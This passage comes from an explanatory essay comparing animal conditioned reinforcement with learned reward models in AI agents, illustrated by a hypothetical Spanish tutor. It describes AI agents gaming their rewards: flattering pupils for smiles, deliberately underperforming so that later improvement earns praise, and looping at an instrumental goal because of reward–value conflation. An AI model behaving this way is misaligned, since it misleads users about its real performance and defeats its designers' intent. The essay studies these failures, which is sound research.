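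The reply shows that the second step is possible, but the devaluation results don't require it. In a temporal-difference agent, the click's stored value is enough to strengthen lever-pressing, even if the food has since been devalued. The agent would behave like Parkinson's rats without any change in its reward function. The two explanations should predict different behaviour over time, because stored value shrinks with every click that brings no food, while a click that had become a reward in its own right would keep its effect. Rats do gradually stop pressing, which favours stored value, though Rigoli could answer that the animal relearns its reward function as well.

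Part of the disagreement is about words. Rigoli uses "reward function" for the numbers a brain attaches to outcomes when it makes a decision. Sutton and Barto place reward outside the agent, so for them nothing the agent learns can become reward. But predicting reward also differs in practice from adding to it, and a theorem from reinforcement learning makes the difference precise.

### When an added reward is harmless

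Designers often add small rewards for signs of progress, because an agent that gets a reward only at the end learns slowly. This is called shaping, and it can go wrong. In one case, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) which added rewards are safe. The designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, for example a higher number the closer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from one state to the next, the added reward is

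F = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

The agent therefore gains by entering a promising state and pays when it leaves. Over a long run, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

Every potential except the first cancels out. Whatever the agent does, the bonuses change its total reward by the same amount, so the policy that was best without them is still best. (If the task has an end, the potential of the final state must be 0.) Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a bonus for moving between states doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best.

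Suppose the designers of the Spanish tutor reward it for the pupil's progress and add a bonus for smiles, with γ at 0.9. A tutor that flatters the pupil at every other exchange gets a smile each time it does so. If each smile adds 1, the total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. If good teaching is worth less than that, flattery is the better policy. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that is 1 while the pupil is smiling and 0 otherwise, the first smile adds 0.9. When the smile disappears one step later, the tutor loses 1, which the discount reduces to 0.9, so the total is 0. Keeping the pupil smiling throughout also comes to 0, because each further exchange with a smile subtracts 0.1.

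Few designers of systems that learn from human reactions assign rewards in this way. Park and colleagues, for example, simply added together their storytelling robot's rewards for engagement and retelling. The sum may have worked well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy that maximizes it is also the best for teaching.

The formula for F also strengthens the objection to Rigoli. If the potential is the agent's own value function, the reward plus the bonus is R + γV(new) − V(old), which is the temporal-difference error. An agent that gains 0.8 from hearing a click loses that gain when no food follows. As long as a signal's value works through this difference, the agent doesn't benefit from collecting clicks. If the value instead became a separate reward, received in full at each click, the agent could do best by collecting clicks and neglecting food. Animals sometimes give up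 food for a signal, but that alone doesn't show which mechanism is responsible.

### The comparison with machines

Both the value function and the reward model have something in common with a conditioned reinforcer, but they differ in what can correct them:

| | Rat that works for a click | Agent with a value function | Agent with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rewards the learner without prior learning on its part | Food | The reward | The reward model's score |
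| The signal | The click | A state with high learned value | A smile |
| Source of the signal's worth | The rat's experience | The agent's experience | The designers' training data |
| What lowers it when the benefit stops | Clicks without food | Rewards below the prediction | Retraining by the designers |

A value function resembles a conditioned reinforcer that reward continues to correct. Suppose an agent gets +1 for food, and the programmer changes this to −1 while the agent is switched off. An agent that relies only on stored values will at first keep working for the click that precedes food, like the rats in a devaluation test. But each click now leads to less reward than the agent predicted, so the click's stored value falls until the agent stops working for it.

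A reward model resembles a conditioned reinforcer that has replaced the primary one. A devaluation test on the Spanish tutor could, for example, use pupils who smile at everything, so that smiles no longer accompany any learning. The tutor would keep seeking smiles, because each one would bring exactly the score the tutor predicted, leaving no prediction error to correct.

Correction by reward can make things worse when the reward is wrong. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about hypothetical brain-like AI, describes temporal-difference learning as continually bringing an agent's desires closer to its reward function. If the reward function has errors, the desires eventually fit it "too well", and the agent exploits those errors. Early in training, an AI tutor might overlook that its reward model overrates polite smiles. With further training, its value function would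 learn to predict those smiles accurately, and its policy would seek them out.

The comparison fails in several places. A rat that has learned to value a click for itself still gets hungry, and food still rewards it. The tutor has no similar need for the pupil to make progress. The rat's attachment to the click is also partial, since it varies between rats and may disappear when there are several foods to keep track of. The tutor's interest in smiles is completely independent of the pupil's progress, because progress can affect its reward only through the pupil's reaction.

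The signal also gets its value in a different way. A rat won't work for a noise that has never come before anything valuable, but designers can train a reward model on labelled smiles before the agent exists. The results on the order of training therefore have no direct counterpart in the reward model, though they do have one in the value function that the agent learns from it.

The network that Silver and Sutton propose falls between the two machine cases. It supplies the reward, but users' reports of satisfaction keep adjusting the network, somewhat as food keeps adjusting the value of a click.

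A better understanding of people wouldn't necessarily change what the tutor seeks. A goal tracker that knows the sugar is bad visits the receptacle less, because that knowledge lowers the value of a visit. A capable tutor might detect that a pupil is smiling out of politeness. That would help it predict when the pupil will smile, but the smile would still earn the same reward.

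## How learned rewards drift

A learned reward that is accurate when training ends can be wrong a year later. Suppose the Spanish tutor's reward model scores smiles highly because, in its training data, pupils smiled when they had learned something. That link could break, for example when the course reaches grammar that pupils learn only through tedious drills. Even if the link holds, the tutor's behaviour around smiles could change. Pupils could also start smiling at different things, perhaps because good lessons no longer surprise them. Psychologists and roboticists have observed changes similar to all three.

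### When food stops following the click

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, extinction is only a loss of value. With a learning rate of 0.2, a click worth 0.67 falls below 0.01 after twenty clicks without food. From then on, the rule's predictions are almost the same as for an animal that never heard the click paired with food.

Real animals don't forget so thoroughly. *The computational nature of memory modification* says the main weakness of the rule and of many similar models is that they treat extinction as unlearning. An extinguished response often comes back if the experimenter just waits (spontaneous recovery). It can also come back after the animal gets some food without the signal (reinstatement) or returns to the place where it first learned the connection (renewal).

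In a typical renewal experiment, an animal learns in one cage that a light comes before food. In a second cage, it sees the light without food until it stops responding. When it returns to the first cage, it responds again. According to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, researchers have found this in humans, rodents and pigeons, with both pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. Returning to the original place seems to matter more than simply changing places. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats that had learned to expect alcohol or sugar responded again when they returned to where they had learned it. Only some rats responded again in a third, unfamiliar place. Rats that had learned to respond and then stopped responding in the same place did not start again when they moved to another.

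Such experiments mostly measure how an animal reacts when a signal appears, not whether it will work to make the signal appear. Rigoli considers it an open question whether conditioned reinforcers recover in the same way. One partial exception is Wan, Torregrossa and colleagues (2014), *Activation of Exchange Protein Activated by cAMP in the Rat Basolateral Amygdala*. Their rats pressed a lever for cocaine, and each dose came with ten seconds of light and tone. The researchers mention their earlier finding that presenting the light and tone 120 times without cocaine was enough to extinguish the cue's effect on behaviour, but that the effect returned if the rats were tested in a different place from the extinction sessions. In their usual test, however, the rats press a lever that once delivered cocaine, so some of the pressing may be left over from that. A cleaner test gives the rats a new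 response, such as poking their nose into a hole, that has only ever produced the cue. Wan and colleagues ran this test too, but to study a drug's effect on memory.

A machine's value function can lose a learned value as completely as the Rescorla-Wagner rule implies, but only if the machine can't tell contexts apart. A neural network that receives the context as input could behave more like the rats. If designers retrain the tutor's reward model on pupils at one school who smile at everything, the model might learn to ignore smiles there but keep rewarding them everywhere else.

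### The raccoon that kept its coins

Behaviour towards a signal can also drift even when food still follows the signal as reliably as before. By 1961, Keller and Marian Breland's business had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shop displays and television. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures.

The Brelands tried to train a tame raccoon to put coins into a metal box in exchange for food. It quickly learned to pick up a coin. When the Brelands introduced the box, the raccoon had trouble letting go: it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and held it for several seconds before dropping it. Then the Brelands required two coins for each reward, and the raccoon spent up to several minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing and dipping earned no food, yet the behavior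 got worse over time, and the Brelands gave up on their planned display of a raccoon with a piggy bank.

Pigs had a similar problem with large wooden coins. At first a pig carried each coin straight to the bank. Over weeks or months it began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier only strengthened the behaviour. About a fifth of the chickens that had learned to peck plastic capsules off a slide also began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

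In raccoons, pigs and chickens, trained behaviour gave way to the species' own way of handling food, which the Brelands named instinctive drift. Raccoons rub crayfish to remove the shell, pigs root for food, and chickens pound seed pods and insects. The Brelands picked their examples "more or less at random" from many failures and give few numbers, so the article can't show how common drift was, but it came up in one pig after another. The animals were also working harder for less food, which the conditioning theory of the time did not predict.

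Instinct explains which behaviours intruded, but not why they did so after training had already succeeded. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, suggest that the coin first has to become a conditioned reinforcer. In their model an animal chooses among acts by the rule

probability of an act ∝ e^(β × learned value of the act)

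A larger β makes the animal more responsive to the act's value. Enquist and colleagues set β to 3 for keeping a coin and to 1 for everything else, to represent an inborn tendency to hold on to food. Suppose the raccoon can only keep the coin or deposit it, and depositing it is worth 2. Before the coin is associated with food, keeping it is worth 0, and the raccoon keeps it about 12% of the time. As the association forms, the value of keeping the coin might rise to 1. That is still half the value of depositing it, but the raccoon now keeps it 73% of the time. Without the bias, it would do so 27% of the time. In Enquist and colleagues' simulation, the animal first learned to deposit the coin and later mostly kept it, as the Brelands' raccoon did.

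Enquist and colleagues chose the bias to produce this result, so the simulation shows only that the explanation could work. The explanation does account for the delay, and it also fits other cases. For example, pigeons peck at a light that comes on just before food, although pecking has no effect on the food. The rats that kept pressing a lever while sugar was on its way may have been doing something similar.

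This kind of drift is probably the least likely to carry over to machines. The raccoon was rewarded correctly. It got food only when it deposited the coins, so it lost food by keeping them. In the model, the drift happens because the choice rule can favour an act that the animal values less. Standard learning algorithms avoid such rules. A chatbot has tendencies from its earlier training, but reinforcement learning should weaken any that reduce its reward.

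Long practice can also change what controls a behaviour. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many times may keep pressing after the food has become repellent to it, which psychologists call a habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that predictability matters as well as repetition. Pressing became a habit when rats could earn food during every 30-second tone, but rats that could earn it during only half the tones still stopped pressing once the food made them sick, even though both groups had earned the same number of rewards. Bouton attributes this to animals paying less attention to what they are doing when the result is certain. After a habit has formed, unexpected food or a change of place can make the rat sensitive to the food's value again, so Bouton compares habit learning to extinction, which suppresses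 earlier learning without erasing it.

### When the caregiver leaves

Adults teach children a great deal through praise and disapproval, and extinction makes it puzzling that children don't abandon all of it as soon as no adult is watching. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose in *Value Internalization* that a learner builds an internal model of the caregiver's reactions and uses it as a reward when the caregiver is away.

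One test of the idea used a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green goal square. The agent had 20 steps in each episode, and at each step it could turn or move forward. Moving forward carried a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 whenever the agent reached the green square, after which a new random grid appeared. When the caregiver was present throughout, the agent's performance became nearly optimal. In another condition, the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, and the agent's performance soon fell to zero. Moving forward was still penalized but no longer led to any reward, so the agent's best policy was never to move forward.

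Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a neural network that took in the situation and the chosen action and predicted the caregiver's reward. It trained on the rewards that the agent had received while the caregiver was present. The agent's total reward at each step was

cost of moving + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted reward

where P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. With this addition, the agent went on reaching the goal as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

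The internal reward also helped with new tasks. Some agents trained with one obstacle and then faced five after the caregiver left. Those that kept learning from the internal reward did significantly better than agents that stopped learning, and about as well as agents that still received the caregiver's rewards. In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the goal, which that player could do only if the agent first moved a boulder out of the way. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a human caregiver would probably praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder. An agent like theirs would then learn to value moving boulders whether or not that helped anyone.

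Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained a version of the internal model on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell. In their example, the agent moved in loops without reaching the green square, because the model's inconsistent scores rewarded looping. They found that each doubling of the training data cut the model's error about tenfold. If that held over the whole range, the error with a twelfth of the data would be several thousand times as large as with all of it.

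The agent's behaviour could drift without any change in its internal reward model. While the caregiver was present, the agent learned from the caregiver's rewards, so errors in the model had no effect on its behaviour. Once the caregiver left, the agent learned from the model instead, and further training led it towards whatever the model overrated. With no outside reward to correct it, an internal reward that protects good behaviour from extinction can also preserve bad behaviour.

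Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the drawbacks of getting one more reward from the caregiver outweigh the benefit. The designers of an AI tutor could use the same rule to decide when to stop collecting exam results and rely on the reward model alone. But they would need to estimate how much harm the reward model's remaining errors could do, and they could learn little about that from how well the tutor performed while exam results still guided it.

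### Praise for getting better

The simulated caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 every time, however skilled the agent had become, whereas human teachers raise their standards. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. After each step, people gave feedback by moving a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

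The researchers had programmed the dog's moves in advance. For two rounds it walked through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. They had told each group to expect this by describing the dog as "bad", "alright" or "good". In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback on its first step:

| What the dog had done before | Average feedback | Median feedback |
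|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Taken the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been bad tended to praise the same step that everyone else tended to punish. Earlier researchers had noticed that people give less feedback as training goes on, which might only mean that they get tired. Tiredness doesn't explain why the two groups reacted to the same step in opposite ways.

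MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback approximates what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage* of an act:

advantage = value of this act − average value of what the agent would normally do here

Suppose that walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The advantage of the detour is then +6 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −4 for the good dog. The signs match the feedback given to the bad and good dogs, but the alright dog got the harshest average score, not the 0 that the formula gives. Its trainers may have compared the detour with the best route, which they were supposed to teach, and lost patience when the dog made no progress. The formula does explain why praise fades. Once an agent always performs the good act, that act is no better than usual, so its advantage is 0.

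A trainer's changing standards cause problems for a program that treats feedback as a fixed measure of quality. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this using a wheeled robot and TAMER, a framework in which an agent learns to predict a trainer's key presses. The robot was supposed to stay still when it saw a pink ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first gave it many rewards in quick succession for staying still in front of the ball, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then drove forward. TAMER had come to predict more than one reward for staying still, so the single reward lowered that estimate below the one for driving and made the correct behaviour less likely.

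Their own algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback to change the policy directly:

change in policy = learning rate × feedback × direction that makes the recent act more likely

With COACH, any praise makes the agent more likely to repeat an action, and silence leaves its policy unchanged. If people's feedback equals the advantage, the algorithm provably converges to a policy that no small change would improve. A robot trained with COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER managed only the three simplest. One of the researchers did the training, using methods that suited COACH, so this was more a demonstration than a fair comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the algorithm to agents that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

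An AI tutor that tries to maximise the scores from a fixed reward model would be in the same position as TAMER. A pupil might beam after a short conversation in Spanish in the first week, but only nod after an equally good lesson in the tenth. The tutor would then get less reward for teaching just as well, and it would learn to teach well less often if something more novel or flattering still got a smile. Retraining the reward model on the pupil's recent satisfaction wouldn't necessarily help, because satisfaction also depends on what the pupil has come to expect. Regular tests of the pupil's Spanish would give the designers a measure that doesn't shift with those expectations.

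### Which drift an agent can steer

Some drift happens whatever the agent does, such as when a caregiver leaves, a syllabus changes, or a new class arrives whose pupils smile less. The agent may adapt to these changes. It can also cause drift when people judge it against its past behaviour, because each act can then affect how they judge the next one.

This may give an agent that adds up praise over time a reason to get worse on purpose. Suppose a pupil gives the tutor 1 point when its teaching improves and takes away 1 when it gets worse. With γ at 0.9, a tutor that improves once and stays good earns 1 in total, while one that alternates between good and bad lessons earns only about 0.5. But if the pupil is polite and takes away only half a point, alternating earns about 2.9. The simulated cyclist that rode in circles exploited the same kind of imbalance. MacGlashan and colleagues report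 that earlier attempts to maximise human feedback as a reward often led to such cycles.

An agent could also keep people's expectations low without ever getting worse. A pupil can't see a tutor's policy directly and has to infer it from the lessons so far. A tutor could therefore start below its actual ability and improve a little each week, earning praise for progress it could have delivered at once.

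Whether an agent has an incentive to manage people's expectations depends on how it uses their feedback. TAMER in its original form chooses the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback, so it gains nothing from doing badly in one lesson to make the next look better. COACH treats praise as a comment on a recent action and doesn't try to accumulate it. An agent that maximises its long-run total of praise does have this incentive.

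If designers keep retraining the reward model on new reactions, as in Silver and Sutton's proposal, the agent's acts can also influence what it will be rewarded for later. Whether this helps the agent depends on what the designers retrain the model against. Suppose the tutor ends each lesson by asking for a kind word, and its pupils soon say "thanks, that helped" out of routine. If the designers use test results, the model will learn to give these pupils' thanks little weight, and asking for them will stop raising the tutor's reward. If they use reported satisfaction, and pupils who sound grateful also tend to report being satisfied, the model may come to score thanks even more highly.

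## When the signal is preferred to what it signalled

Devaluation tests make the food worthless. In other experiments, the food keeps its value but the animal must give up some of it to get the signal, and pigeons often do. A machine with a learned reward can make a similar trade, giving up the intended outcome to stay next to a sign of it. In a small enough example, we can calculate exactly when this happens.

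### Less food with better signals

Suppose a pigeon can peck one of two keys. After a peck on the left key, the light is red 20% of the time, and food always follows a red light ten seconds later. The other 80% of the time, the light is blue and no food comes. After a peck on the right key, the light is green or yellow, and food follows either colour half the time. The right key therefore gives two and a half times as much food. The left key's lights are more informative, but the pigeon can't use the information because it has already chosen. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall found that pigeons strongly prefer the left key.

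Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, ran a simpler version with ten hungry pigeons. One option led either to a light that always preceded food or to ten seconds of darkness without food. The other always led to a light that preceded food half the time. At first both options gave food on 50% of trials, and the pigeons chose the one with the reliable light 89% of the time. When the researchers cut food from the preferred option to 25% and later 12.5% of trials, the pigeons still chose it 80% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers made the other light a better predictor of food, but the preference weakened only when both lights predicted food with certainty.

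Smith, Beckmann and Zentall (2017) made the choice more like a bet in *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*. Ten pigeons chose between one certain food pellet and a gamble for four. The chance of winning fell in stages from 100% to 6.25%, and below 25% the gamble was the worse choice. In one condition, a "jackpot" light came on before each win and no light came on before a loss. In the other, the same light appeared after every gamble.

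Without the jackpot light, the pigeons switched to the certain pellet at almost exactly the right point, when the chance of winning was 20 to 25%. With it, they hardly changed their choices, even when the gamble yielded a quarter of a pellet on average. Over the last five sessions, they earned a mean of 51.2 food rewards on choice trials with the light and 91.5 without it. Each of the ten pigeons went through both conditions and earned more without the light. Adding an explicit signal for losses made no significant difference. When the gamble required 16 pecks instead of one, the pigeons chose it less often in both conditions, but the drop was smaller with the jackpot light.

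The preference depends on timing. McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice*, again offered food on 20% of trials with informative lights or on 50% without them. They varied how long the pigeons had to keep pecking before a choice took effect:

| Experiment | Time or pecks needed to choose | Food with informative signals | Food without | Choices of the informative option |
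|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, 2016 | One peck | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| | One peck | 25% | 50% | 87% |
| | One peck | 12.5% | 50% | 80% |
| McDevitt and colleagues, first experiment | One peck | 20% | 50% | 92% |
| | 30 seconds on average | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| McDevitt and colleagues, second experiment | 1.7 seconds on average | 20% | 50% | 96% |
| | 4.75 seconds on average | 20% | 50% | 65% |
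| | 35 seconds on average | 20% | 50% | 6% |

Pigeons don't always prefer a good signal to more food. The same birds gave up most of their food for the signal when they could choose with a single peck, but chose the option with more food when choosing took half a minute.

### Good news or a taste for information

Psychologists have two main explanations for these results. The first is that the light that promises food is a conditioned reinforcer, and it strengthens the choice that produced it more than the bad-news light weakens it. The second is that animals find it rewarding to stop being uncertain, whether the news is good or bad.

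The dispute began with experiments in which animals gave up no food to get information. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) describes one by L. B. Wyckoff. Pecking a white key produced food during some periods and not during others, and the pigeon couldn't tell which kind of period it was in. If it stepped on a pedal, the key turned red in periods with food and green in periods without. The pigeons learned to step on the pedal, although this had no effect on when food was available.

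Later experimenters removed one of the two signals. In several of these experiments, the bad-news signal alone wasn't enough to keep pigeons working. A taste for information doesn't explain this, because the absence of the bad-news signal is good news, so the pigeons could still learn everything they could before. The amount of information also predicts their choices poorly. A signal removes one bit of uncertainty when the chance of food is 50%, but only 0.54 bits when it is 12.5%. In the 2016 experiment, reducing the chance from 50% to 12.5% also removed three quarters of the option's food, yet preference for that option fell only from 89% to 80%.

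The results on timing also support the first explanation. McDevitt and colleagues assumed that a signal becomes a conditioned reinforcer if it means that food is closer. When choosing takes a single peck, an uninformative light adds little to what the pigeon already knew, while a good-news light means that food is definitely coming. When choosing takes half a minute, any light means that much of the wait is over, so the good-news light has less of an advantage. Their model had no adjustable numbers and predicted the reversal in advance. An explanation based on a simple taste for information wouldn't have predicted it, because the lights were equally informative in both cases.

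Monkeys provide better evidence of a preference for information. According to the 2022 paper, they will give up some water to learn how large the next drink will be, and this preference is correlated with activity in neurons that also respond to primary rewards. But half of such signals are good news, so the result doesn't rule out conditioned reinforcement.

In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave eight goldfish a choice between two options. Both gave food half the time after a five-second wait, but only one signalled the result in advance. After more than 500 choices each, the fish as a group had no preference. They stayed near the feeder when the signal meant food was coming and swam away when it meant none was, so they had learned what the signals meant. Since goldfish can learn from conditioned reinforcers, the researchers argue that conditioned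 reinforcement isn't enough to produce the preference for the signalled option seen in birds and mammals.

Another result in the same paper weakens this argument. When the fish could choose directly between signals, they chose the guaranteed-food signal over the signal for a 50% chance of food 46% of the time, and the no-food signal over the 50% signal 17% of the time. They apparently valued the guaranteed-food signal no more than the 50% signal, and the no-food signal much less. The conditioned-reinforcement account wouldn't predict that an animal with these preferences would favor the informative option. The researchers acknowledge that the no-food signal may have deterred the fish.

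For pigeons, then, conditioned reinforcement explains more of the evidence, though it has to assume that they combine the values of the signals in an odd way. A temporal-difference agent would value each key at the average of what follows it. In Stagner and Zentall's experiment, that average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 for the left key and 0.5 for the right, so the agent would peck the right key. The pigeons behave as if the left key were worth close to 1, the value of its red light, and largely ignore how rarely that light appears.

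This preference may be less foolish in the wild. Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues found that starlings preferred a signalled 5% chance of food to an unsignalled 50%. They proposed, as the 2025 paper mentions, that a wild bird that learns early that a hunt will fail can usually abandon it and look elsewhere, so the bad news does it little harm. In the laboratory, the bird has to wait out the delay anyway.

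### Pecking a light at the cost of food

Pigeons also lose food by approaching a signal that appears regardless of what they do. In the 1970s, Eliot Hearst and Herbert Jenkins placed a light well away from the feeder in a long box. Food was available for a few seconds after the light went off, whatever the pigeons had done. Many went to the light and pecked it, then hurried back to the feeder, often too late to get all the grain.

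In omission experiments, the animal loses the food whenever it responds to the signal. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, describe the best-known one, by David and Harriet Williams. A key lit up for six seconds and food followed, unless the pigeon pecked the key. All ten pigeons trained this way from the start began to peck, and all but one kept doing so. Other pigeons, which had first earned food by pecking, kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials after pecking began to cancel the food.

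In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared trials on which a peck cancelled the food with trials on which pecking made no difference, using a different key colour for each. They concluded that the pigeons were sensitive to losing the food, though not enough to stop pecking. The birds also differed widely. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* notes that one pigeon in the original experiment collected more than 90% of the available food. The paper presents a computer model that combines two learning systems. With one set of parameters it reproduces this bird's behaviour, and with another it reproduces the behaviour of the birds that kept losing food.

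Rats vary in a similar way. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) pooled data on 1,878 rats and found that sign trackers and goal trackers had emerged as two groups by the fourth day of training.

The light comes on whether or not the pigeon pecks, so the omission results don't show that it prefers the light to food. *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973) reports an experiment in which pecks cancelled food on trials with one key colour and electric shocks on trials with another. The pigeons pecked when this lost them food and failed to peck when it would have spared them a shock. This suggests that pecking, much like the raccoon's urge to rub its coins, comes from the expectation of food, whatever the pecking achieves. The choice experiments are better evidence of a preference, because there the pigeon's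 act determines which signals it will see.

Neither kind of mistake should be common in standard learning algorithms, which average over good and bad news and have no built-in tendency to peck. But they can make a similar mistake if the signal itself earns reward.

### An agent that stops one step before the goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, constructed an environment with three states to show how this can happen. In their terms, these are a common state, an *instrumental goal*, which is useful only for what it leads to, and a *terminal goal*, which is worth having for itself. The Spanish tutor can serve as an illustration. Suppose it gives ordinary lessons until the pupil is ready for exam preparation. The pupil dislikes the preparation but needs it to pass the exam, and after passing goes back to ordinary lessons at the next level.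 At each step the tutor can try to move on or stay where it is:

| State | True reward | If the tutor moves on | If it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lessons | 0 | Exam preparation with probability ε, otherwise more ordinary lessons | More ordinary lessons |
| Exam preparation | −1 | Passed exam | More exam preparation |
| Passed exam | M | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary lessons |

M is large, and ε is small because pupils are rarely ready. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step. Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. A tutor that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps on ordinary lessons, one on preparation and one on the passed exam. It earns 0 − 1 + 20 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. This matches Marklund and colleagues' general formula for the best policy, ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). A tutor that reaches exam preparation and stays there earns −1 per step, the worst possible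 average.

Now suppose the reward model makes one mistake and gives exam preparation a score of 1 instead of −1. Passing the exam still earns 20.

| Policy | True reward per step | Reward model's score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 19/102, about 0.19 | 21/102, about 0.21 |
| Always give ordinary lessons | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in exam preparation | −1 | 1 |

The reward model scores endless preparation about five times as high as teaching the pupil properly. Passing the exam gives a reward of 20, but the tutor then has to go through about 100 ordinary lessons before it can get any more, so the average is about 0.2 per step. Preparation gives only 1, but the tutor can get it at every step. The tutor would therefore keep preparing for ever if preparation scored anything above about 0.2.

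It is this sensitive because the environment has a valuable terminal goal that the agent can't reach often and an instrumental goal that is easy to hold on to, although it is bad in itself. If the tutor could give an exam every other day, a score of 1 for preparation would do no harm.

### How much of a mixture it takes

The mistake in this example isn't arbitrary. Exam preparation is unpleasant, but it has a high value, because a passed exam comes next. People often treat such things as good in themselves, and a reward model can learn to do the same. Marklund and colleagues call this *conflation* of reward and value. A learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value function V if

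c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the scores, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The degree of conflation is β. If β is 1, the reward model has learned the value function and nothing else.

V here measures how much better a state is than average, counting everything that follows under the best policy. If ordinary lessons have a value of 0, exam preparation has a value of about 18.6: the next two steps bring −1 and then 20, compared with about 0.37 for two average steps. A passed exam has a value of about 19.8. With β at 0.1, the reward model's score for preparation is

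0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96

and the tutor never leaves it. In fact, β only has to exceed about 0.06. A reward model that is 93% true reward and 7% value therefore produces the worst possible policy. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this environment. However small the degree of conflation, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε small enough.

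The safe form of shaping can use the value function as its potential without harm because the bonuses cancel out over time. But a reward model that has conflated reward and value rewards the agent again at every step, so adding value this way can be harmful.

An act's advantage, measured here against the best policy, is much safer as a reward. Moving on from exam preparation has an advantage of 0, while staying has one of −1 − 0.19 = −1.19, so the tutor has no reason to stay. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others, which found that rewarding the exact advantage leaves the best policies unchanged. But when the learned scores only approximated the advantage, agents trained to maximise them did poorly in a set of test environments.

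### Why people's preferences lead to conflation

When a reward model learns from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour, the standard method assumes that

probability of choosing clip A = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

where σ is a function that turns a difference of 0 into 50%, a difference of 2 into 88% and a large difference into almost 100%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

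The standard formula counts only what happens within the clips, but people also think about what will happen next. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot that should reach the corner of a grid. According to the formula, people should have no preference between two clips in which the robot doesn't reach the corner, but they would prefer the one in which it gets closer.

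In the tutoring example, suppose clip A goes from an ordinary lesson to exam preparation, and clip B goes from an ordinary lesson to another one. If people judged by true reward alone, A would be worse by 1 and they would choose it about 27% of the time. But people who know that the exam comes next also count the value of the last state. That makes A better by 18.6, so they choose it almost every time. The reward model can fit these choices only by scoring preparation itself 18.6 higher than an ordinary lesson, since it has no separate place to record that preparation is good because of the exam.

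Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They assume that people compare single steps from the same starting state, that the comparisons link all the states, and that the amount of data is unlimited. The learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, which is the highest possible degree of conflation. If people also judge value correctly, the agent in the three-state environment stays at the instrumental goal whenever

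M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

With ε at 1/100, the right-hand side is about 1.01. An exam worth barely more than the unpleasantness of preparing for it is enough.

Better human judgement doesn't prevent the failure, because the proof already assumes that people know exactly what each state is worth. More data doesn't help either, since the error comes from the formula used to interpret the data. Longer clips should help somewhat, because they contain more of the true reward, but Marklund and colleagues expect the result to remain a mixture of reward and value. In their example, even a small share of value can be enough to cause the failure.

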